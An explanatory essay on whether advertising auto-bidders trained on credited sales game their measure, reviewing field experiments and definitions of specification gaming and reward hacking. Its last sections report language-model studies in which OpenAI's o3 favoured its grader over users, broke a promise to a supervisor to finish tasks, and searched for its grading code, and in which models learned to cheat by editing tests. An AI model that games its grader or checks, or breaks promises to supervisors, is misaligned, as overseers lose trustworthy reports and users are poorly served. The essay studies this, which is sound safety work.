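*A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* reports a live test at the Japanese advertising company CyberAgent. A department store chain wanted more visits to its stores, which the researchers counted using phone location data. They divided users into five groups of about 267,000 each for one week in autumn 2020. One group saw no ads, one got CyberAgent's usual bidder, and the other three got different lift-based bidders.

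Two of the lift-based bidders corrected for CyberAgent's past targeting by weighting their training data. If only one in ten people of a certain kind had gone without ads, each of those people counted ten times. This removes the bias only if the company's records include everything that influenced who saw the ads, a condition that doesn't apply when people are chosen at random.

| Bidder | Budget | Visits compared with no ads | Lift, usual bidder = 1 | Cost per incremental visit, usual bidder = 1 |
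|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1.0 | +0.4% | 1.0 | 1.000 |
| Lift-based, uncorrected | 0.1 | +1.5% | 4.1 | 0.024 |
| Lift-based, corrected | 0.1 | +1.8% | 4.8 | 0.021 |
| Lift-based, corrected and capped | 0.1 | +1.6% | 4.4 | 0.023 |

The striking results in the last two columns are weak evidence. The difference in visits between any two groups has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so none of the four bidders had a detectable effect. The 4.8 is a ratio of two numbers whose true values could both be zero. Even with the three lift-based groups combined, their advantage over the usual bidder is 1.2 points, with a standard error of 1.8.

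The lift-based bidders also had only a tenth of the usual bidder's budget. The cost figures are 0.1 divided by the lift ratio, so a factor of ten in the apparent saving comes from the smaller budget. A fair comparison would have given the usual bidder a small budget too, since it might then have bought only its best opportunities.

The results are somewhat better evidence that lift-based bidding doesn't have to hurt the bidding firm. CyberAgent charged by the click, so the researchers multiplied the predicted lift by the predicted chance of a click. The corrected bidders spent 41% to 45% less on ad space per dollar of click fees. The uncorrected bidder saved only 9% with the same small budget, so the budget probably doesn't explain the whole saving. Yahoo's test remains the stronger evidence that advertisers benefit, because its bidders had equal budgets.

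*From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer LinkedIn system that targets estimated lift when allocating marketing in the site's feed. A model predicts what each member would do with and without a promotion. The system adds some randomness so that every permitted choice has a chance of being tried, then allocates the promotions across tens of millions of members within shared limits.

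In a live test, the system raised LinkedIn's main measure of long-term value by 7.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 14.1%. The gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Wei and colleagues tested the system as a whole, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from targeting lift. The system doesn't bid in auctions, where rivals affect the price of each ad. Meta's incremental attribution is a closer example of predicted lift guiding ads in an auction.

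### Why credited sales remain the usual signal

Most auto-bidders still learn from credited sales, which are plentiful and arrive quickly. *Generative Auto-Bidding in Large-Scale Competitive Auctions via Diffusion Completer-Aligner* (2025) describes a bidder at Kuaishou designed to maximize conversions within an advertiser's limits. In a seven-day test with about 14,700 campaigns a day, it raised conversions by an average of 2.0%.

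Measuring a similar change in lift would be much harder. Nobody can observe one person's lift, so the bidder has to compare groups, and the groups need to be large. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives the standard formula, which for the usual settings is

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group, p is the average buying rate and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

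Suppose an ad raises the buying rate from 1.00% to 1.05%. Then p is 1.025% and d is 0.05 percentage points, so the test needs about 636,000 people per group, or nearly 1.3 million in total. If the effect were half as large, the test would need four times as many people. The lost sales are a smaller problem, since an advertiser that withheld the ad from 636,000 people would lose about 318 sales and save the price of the ads.

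A test of that size can usually detect the effect but estimates its size only roughly. To estimate the lift to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, the advertiser would need about 31 million people in each group. Estimating the buying rate with the same precision would take about 36,000 people. This gives an engineer who wants stable bids for many different audiences a good reason to train the bidder on p.

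The three audiences in the earlier invented example also differ greatly in how hard their lift is to detect.

| Audience | Buy without the ad | Buy with the ad | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand searchers | 9.9% | 10% | 1.4 million |
| Past site visitors | 3% | 4% | 5,300 |
| Strangers | 0.2% | 1% | 1,500 |

The ads that waste the most money need by far the largest test, because their lift is tiny and the high baseline adds noise. The advertiser can run a smaller test if it only wants to know whether the ads pay for themselves. At 50 cents a click and $200 in profit per sale, the ads would need a lift of 0.25 percentage points to break even, and a test with about 225,000 people per group would be enough to detect that.

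Sales in dollars are noisier still, because customers spend very different amounts. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyzed 25 experiments in which large American retailers and brokerages spent $2.8 million on ads. The median confidence interval for the return on that spending was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a typical result could be consistent with both a large loss and a large profit.

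An earlier draft, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), works through a typical retail campaign that cost 14 cents per person. People spent an average of $7, with a standard deviation of $75. At a 50% profit margin, the ads would have to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. An experiment with 200,000 people would detect that increase about 26% of the time, and one with 2 million would detect it about 95% of the time. Only 3 of the 25 experiments were large enough to reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. Lewis and Rao caution that these results may not apply to small companies or new products.

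Lewis and Rao also explain why giving up on experiments would be worse. If an ad costs half a cent to show and a sale earns $30, the ad pays for itself if it causes one extra sale per 6,000 views. They calculate that if the people who see the ad are 10% more likely to buy anyway, this difference is 600 times the ad's effect. That figure is correct only if they mean ten percentage points, which is a large difference. But even if 1.0% of the people who don't see the ad buy, and 1.1% of those who see it would have bought anyway, the difference is still six times the ad's effect.

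Measuring something more common than purchases can reduce the noise. Lewis and Wong suggest visits to the advertiser's site, which are more frequent and respond more to ads, as page views did in Facebook's experiments. However, a bidder that maximizes extra visits may show ads to people who browse but never buy.

Predictions of who will buy can also be a better guide to lift than the eBay results suggest. In *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?*, Fernández-Loría, Hou and Loría (2022) start from the idea that an ad can most easily influence people who are undecided. Suppose an ad raises everyone's odds of buying by 65%. A 1% chance becomes 1.6%, a 10% chance becomes 15.5% and a 90% chance becomes 93.7%, so the lift is largest for the person who started at 10%. Since few people have anywhere near a 50% chance of buying a given product, ranking them by their baseline chance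 would often put them in roughly the right order of lift.

In an advertising experiment with 14 million users, estimating individual lift was more useful for more selective campaigns. For a campaign that could reach only the top 1% of people, ranking by estimated lift beat the best ranking based on baselines after the experiment had shown ads to just a few thousand people. After it had shown ads to a million, ranking by lift nearly tripled the campaign's effect. For a campaign that could reach half of people, ranking by lift made no detectable difference, even after the experiment had shown ads to 8.3 million.

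The argument for ranking by baseline fails when people with the same baseline respond differently. Someone who types a shop's name and someone comparing several shops may be equally likely to buy from it, but an ad is much more likely to sway the second person. Fernández-Loría and colleagues find that learning such differences generally takes far more data than learning how the average lift varies with the baseline. Brand searches are an easier case because the query identifies the group. An advertiser can measure the group's lift with a regional test like eBay's, without estimating anything about individuals.

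## Whether the bidder is exploiting its measurement

An auto-bidder pays a lot for brand searches because the people who make them often buy. One can describe this as software exploiting a flaw in its measurement, or as software following a formula that people gave it. The description covers at least five separate claims, and the evidence for them differs a great deal:

- Credited sales overstate how many sales the ads cause.
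- A bidder trained on credited sales spends more on people who were likely to buy anyway.
- The bidder spends more and more on those people as it learns.
- The bidder wins credit in ways that don't win sales, such as timing an ad to be the last one a buyer clicks.
- The bidder represents credited sales as something different from extra sales, and aims for the credit.

### What the cases support

Credited sales overstated the ads' effect at eBay and in all eight of TikTok's published comparisons, but they can also understate it. One Yahoo advertiser paid for 500 conversions, while its ads caused about 1,100. TikTok's system allows for measured lift above the credited count, which Li and colleagues treat as a possible sign of missing tracking or of ads that increase unpaid demand.

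Credited sales misdirect a bidder when the share of them that the ads caused differs between audiences. If that share were the same for every audience, the total would still be inflated, but the advertiser could correct for this by lowering its target.

The claim that bidders favor likely buyers has the best support. In Frick's experiment with a European retailer, the platform bid more for people who were more likely to buy even when they saw only charity ads. The standard bid of T × p would produce this pattern in any campaign. That doesn't mean those people were hard to influence, and Frick's data were too noisy to show whether they were. Yahoo's test is better evidence on this point, because a bidder using estimated lift got more extra conversions from the same budget, and the gain was clear for two of the five advertisers.

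No published experiment shows a bidder's preference for likely buyers growing as it learns. The closest evidence is Haus' comparison of Meta's Advantage+ campaigns with manual ones, in which Advantage+ lost its early lead. A growing preference could explain this, but so could the manual campaigns' larger delayed effects.

A new campaign could favor likely buyers from its first day, because the platform's conversion model has usually already learned from many other advertisers' sales. This preference could even weaken over time if the campaign quickly buys all the available brand searches and spends any further money elsewhere.

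### Bids that rise after a click

The best evidence on whether bidders optimize for credit comes from the advertising company Criteo. Its advertisers paid per credited sale, and the industry's usual rule gave the credit to the last click in the 30 days before the sale. In *Attribution Modeling Increases Efficiency of Bidding in Display Advertising*, Diemert, Meynet and colleagues (2017) trained bidders on the same Criteo logs under different credit rules. For each of seven test days, they trained the bidders on the previous 21 days.

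One bidder learned from data in which only the last click before a sale counted as a success. Another used the same inputs, but only the first click counted. The last-click bidder bid far above its normal level just after a person clicked an ad, then gradually came back down. The first-click bidder bid below its normal level after a click and later rose above it.

Both cases used the same logs, so people's behavior was identical. The timing of the bids therefore depended on the credit rule, not only on when an ad might persuade someone.

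The last-click bidder bid more just after a person clicked a Criteo ad because its training data contained many successes soon after an earlier click. This falls short of a strategy for winning credit. By then, Criteo is already likely to get the credit if the person buys, and a second click mostly moves the credit from one Criteo ad to another, so a bidder that was good at winning credit would bid less.

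Diemert and colleagues built a third bidder that does account for the credit Criteo already has. It bids in proportion to

CPA × p × (1 − e^(−λδ))

Here p is the chance that a click leads to a credited sale, counting every click before the sale as a success. δ is the time since the person last clicked one of the advertiser's ads through Criteo, and λ is the rate at which Criteo's claim to the credit fades. The fitted λ was 6.25 × 10⁻⁶, presumably per second. The bid would then be 2% of its full value an hour after a click, 42% after a day and 98% after a week.

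This bidder explicitly calculates how much credit another ad would win. The result is probably better for advertisers, who stop paying to show more ads to people who have just clicked. Criteo tested a version of it on live traffic, with users split at random. Its main long-term measure, the value advertisers received minus its cost, rose by 5.5%, although Criteo's short-term revenue fell. Diemert and colleagues had no group without ads, so the test doesn't show how many of the sales were incremental.

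Companies have more ways to win credit than their bidders do. *Beyond Last-Click* (An, Qi and colleagues, 2025) analyzes platforms that delay their reports of clicks. Suppose a person clicks an ad on platform A at 10:40, clicks one on platform B at 10:50 and buys at 11:00. If A waits 15 minutes before reporting its click, the advertiser receives the report at 10:55 and credits A with the sale. If A waits 25 minutes, its report arrives after the purchase and A gets no credit.

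A platform that reports its clicks as later than they were has to choose the delay without knowing when the person will buy. An and colleagues prove that when two similar platforms both do this, the last-click rule may credit the true last click only 34% of the time. They propose a rule that guarantees at least 75% by making each platform's credit depend only on the other platforms' reports. Advertisers often can't detect the delays, because many now rely on the platform's own report of when a click happened. But the paper is a mathematical model of companies that choose their delays, and it has no evidence that a bidder has learned to do the same.

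### No sign of a second quantity

None of these cases suggests that a bidder internally distinguishes credited sales from extra sales. An ordinary conversion model predicts only the chance of a credited sale, and its training data contain little from which it could learn the chance of an extra one.

Yahoo's lift-based bidder calculated both quantities, but only because Xu and colleagues programmed it to and chose which one would set the bid. Nobody appears to have looked inside a commercial bidder for anything similar, so there is no direct evidence either way, but it would be surprising to find it in software this simple.

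The table compares how the main cases were set up. The last row is a study of OpenAI's language model o3, described below.

| Case | Who chose the target | What learned or adapted | What the experimenters varied | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay | eBay's staff | Keyword-bidding software | Ads on or off, by region | Not tracked |
| Yahoo | Advertisers set the fee, Yahoo the bidding rule | Conversion model | Bidder, by user | Not tracked |
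| European retailer | Retailer | Platform's bidder | Retailer or charity ads, by user | Not tracked |
| Criteo | Advertisers set the credit rule, Criteo the training labels | Conversion models | Training labels on past data; bidding rule by user in the live test | Hours after a click, not weeks of learning |
| Caraway | Caraway, from Google's list of goals | Performance Max | Brand searches in or out, by region | Not tracked |
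| TikTok | TikTok's staff | Mainly people moving budgets | Ads on or off | Excess credit fell, without a control group |
| o3 | OpenAI | Language model | Beliefs about what its grader rewards | Rose over four stages of training |

The eBay and Caraway tests varied whether certain ads ran, so they can't show what the software had learned to favor. Only the Criteo comparison changed how sales were credited to ads while keeping the customers the same.

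### Goodhart's forms

The regressional form of Goodhart's law fits the bidder best of those Manheim and Garrabrant describe, because a high rate of credited sales often means that many of the buyers would have bought without the ad. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this form looks easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct the estimate for the expected error. In advertising, that correction requires data on people who didn't see the ad, which most bidders don't have.

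The causal form fits too, as with ads shown to people on their way to the checkout.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) also describes an extremal form, in which the measure and the goal are related differently at the extremes. Brand searchers have the highest buying rate and almost no lift, which looks like an example, but the problem seems to be the kind of person more than the extreme score. People with an ordinary buying rate who had already chosen the shop would probably also show little lift.

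The adversarial form requires somebody to work against the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) limits it to cases where the trained system actively manipulates the measure, and its experiments did not cover such cases because the models were too weak. A platform that delays its click reports would qualify as an adversary, but a bidder that multiplies a target by a probability would not.

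### Specification gaming and reward hacking

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it.

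A bidder that fills a report with sales the advertiser would have had anyway fits this definition if the advertiser wanted extra sales. The definition doesn't require the system to understand anything. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from flawed environments, where an agent finds a bug that lets it skip the task. The bidder has a flawed reward, since the auctions it wins and the purchases people make are real. Changing what counts as a success would fix the problem.

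Some researchers use "reward hacking" for exploiting a measurement during training and "specification gaming" for a finished model doing so in use. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this distinction. It is less clear for auto-bidders, because the sales recorded while they are in use become training data.

The mathematical definitions are stricter. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a measure unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true goal. Credited sales fail this test because, in the earlier three-audience example, moving the budget toward brand searches raised credited sales and cut incremental ones. But almost every imperfect measure fails it. The paper proves that if a system may behave in any way, including at random, two different rewards are unhackable only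 if one of them never varies.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a more practical definition with two conditions. First, the measure must be positively correlated with the true goal under some ordinary way of behaving, called the base policy. This excludes targets that were never sensible. Second, optimizing the measure must serve the true goal worse than the base policy did, which excludes results that are merely mediocre.

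The answer for a bidder depends heavily on the base policy. Take the three-audience example again, with the budget split equally as the base:

- Across the clicks that this budget buys, the correlation between the credited buying rate and the lift is −0.9. Credited sales were a bad measure from the start, so by this definition the later fall in incremental sales isn't reward hacking.
- Now add an equal number of similar opportunities that the advertiser let pass. These produce no credited sales and no lift, and the correlation becomes about +0.04. The same fall now counts as reward hacking, though only just.

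In Meta's experiments on real campaigns, last-click conversions per dollar correlated closely with incremental conversions per dollar, so credited sales were a reasonable measure for comparing campaigns.

Few of the cases clearly meet the other condition. Yahoo's standard bidder and the European retailer's campaign both produced more conversions than no ads. The closest match is the welfare analysis by Frick and colleagues, which suggests that the platform's optimization reduced the retailer's profit. That result comes from a model fitted to one campaign, not from an experiment with an unoptimized bidder.

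### A loophole or an instruction

There is a good case that the bidder found an unintended route to its reward. It learns from past sales, without being told, that brand searchers and people with full shopping carts are worth bidding on, and a better model will find more such people. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar case in a boat-racing game. The designers rewarded a boat for hitting green blocks along the course, and the boat went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

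However, the boat's designers were presumably surprised, while people in advertising have long known about this problem. eBay's head of internet marketing had heard the objection to brand ads by 2006, and Yahoo's researchers published a working alternative in 2016. A company that still rewards its bidder for credited sales is choosing a target with a known flaw.

The platform may also have a reason not to fix the flaw. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes platforms as pursuing the advertiser's goal while also optimizing their own revenue. Yang and colleagues formulate the bidding problem so that it can require the platform's total revenue to be at least what an earlier bidding method would have earned. If a bidder under this requirement spends money on sales that would have happened anyway, the platform may not object, even though the advertiser didn't intend it.

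The incentive doesn't prove that platforms chose the target for this reason. An honest engineer might choose the same target because lift is hard to measure. Criteo also reported its better bidder even though that bidder lowered short-term revenue.

The two descriptions agree about what the software does. Krakovna and colleagues themselves blame specification gaming on the specification, not the learning algorithm. The descriptions differ only on who is responsible, and the history favors blaming people. "Exploiting its measurement" fairly describes the result, but it suggests that the machine discovered more than the evidence supports.

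### Changing only the credit

A platform could find out how closely a bidder follows the credit by changing the attribution rule for a random half of its campaigns. Suppose the new rule gives no credit to clicks on brand-search ads. The customers, the ads and the true value of a sale would stay the same. The test would work like this:

1. Assign whole advertisers at random to the old rule or the new one, so that one company's campaigns don't fall into both groups.
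2. Adjust the targets so that both groups can spend their full budgets. Otherwise the new rule would lower every bid in its group, simply because there is less credit to go around.
3. Keep the advertisers from moving money between campaigns during the test. People follow credit too, as TikTok's staff did when they got corrected figures.
4. Record each week what share of spending goes to brand searchers, past visitors and new people.
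5. Withhold ads from a small random set of people in each audience, to check that the ads' effect on them hasn't changed.

If spending on brand searches falls under the new rule while their lift stays the same, the bidder was basing its bids on credited sales. If spending barely changes, it was basing them on something else, such as a correction for lift built into the platform.

The result is almost certain for a bidder that uses T × p. The test would be more informative for a system like Performance Max, because Google says its attribution already takes experiments into account but doesn't say how much. A third group with frozen bids would also show whether the preference for likely buyers grows.

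The test would be fairly small for an advertising experiment because its main outcome is spending, which the platform records exactly. Suppose the share of spending on brand searches has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between advertisers (an invented figure). Detecting a 5-point difference would then take about 250 advertisers per group. Measuring lift precisely in each audience would take far more data, but step 5 only has to rule out a large change.

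No platform seems to have published such a test. Several changes come close:

- The Criteo comparison changed the credit and kept the customers fixed, but only on past data. The choice of yardstick also decided the winner. Criteo's new bidder scored 12% higher than the last-click bidder when Diemert and colleagues measured value with their own credit model, and 14% lower when they measured it with last-click credit.
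- Google's switch from last click to data-driven attribution had no random comparison group, and it mainly moved credit from one ad to another.
- Haus' tests of Meta's incremental attribution setting compared two targets for the same delivery system. Haus reported the incremental return and not who saw the ads, so its results don't show where the money went.

Even a perfect version of the test couldn't show whether the bidder is exploiting a loophole or following its instruction, since its spending would follow the credit it gets for sales in either case. A thermostat likewise follows a faulty thermometer. Finding out whether a system represents its measure as separate from its goal requires changing what the system believes about the measure without changing the reward itself.

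### A language model and its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. A shorter account appeared as *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. The work concerns the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. As long as the grader rewards helpful answers, a model that tries to please it behaves the same as a model that tries to help its users.

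To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The documents didn't show any model acting on these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

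grader gap = rate of the style when the grader wants it and users don't − rate of the style when users want it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model's output favors the grader's preference over the users'. The model's input must include both preferences because, with only the grader's, the model may treat the users' preference as the same. This happened often enough in early trials to spoil the measurement.

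The researchers applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more at the end than at the start. Its choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

The result was more worrying in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could finish its task only by using it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

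This evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the increase was uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. When they checked the method on models deliberately trained to please one party, it usually identified the right party.

The closest equivalent for a bidder would be to tell it that the credit rule had changed, without giving it any sales credited under the new rule, and see whether its bids changed. An ordinary auto-bidder can't be tested this way because it has no input for that information. It changes its bids only after new labels have changed its predictions.

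Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking excludes systems like this because it requires a model to represent its grader and act on what it believes the grader rewards. They name the circling boat as an example that doesn't qualify. They also separate reward-seeking from reward hacking, since a model could learn a narrow habit of skipping difficult tests without generally acting on beliefs about its grader. The bidder's preference for likely buyers is much more like that habit than reward-seeking.

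The two can be connected in language models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on programming tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding style, the average grader gap was 86 percentage points in one of these models, compared with 33 in its original model, and 15 points in the other, compared with 2 in its original.

### What carries over to more capable agents

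As the bidder shows, a system can drift away from what its owner wants without having any intentions, if its reward includes something other than the goal and it has enough data to find where that something is plentiful. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports a similar result for language models. When placed in four kinds of games with hidden loopholes, one of them involving a misleading metric, the models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

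The advertising cases also show that good results on a measure can hide the problem from the people in charge. At eBay, the figures that managers watched looked excellent for years. Højmark and colleagues warn that in safety tests, a model that aims to please graders may score as well as one that can be trusted. More results of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem in either case, so eBay had to switch the ads off, and the o3 researchers had to test situations where pleasing the grader conflicted with serving the users.

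The bidder has a much smaller range of actions than a language-model agent. Cai and colleagues describe auto-bidding as continually tuning a few parameters, and Yang and colleagues note that platforms typically update these at intervals such as 30 minutes. A bidder can pay more for one person and less for another, but it can't rewrite the attribution rule or look up how the platform calculates credit. Language-model agents can often look up how they are graded. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 opened or searched for the grading code in up to a third of attempts on some tests.

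A bidder also learns one narrow task. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simple mathematical model of training, suggests that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied, because thinking about the reward then helps in many situations. If that is right, a general notion of reward is of little use to a bidder but much more useful to a language model trained on thousands of different tasks. We can therefore learn little from the advertising evidence about how likely such a model is to seek reward.

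Whether a system represents its grader may also affect which remedies work. When an advertiser accurately credits an ordinary bidder for the extra sales its ads cause, the bids improve because the bidder has no other aim. Højmark and colleagues think correcting the feedback may fail with a model that represents its grader, because penalizing bad behavior could teach the model what the grader checks without removing its habit of pleasing graders.
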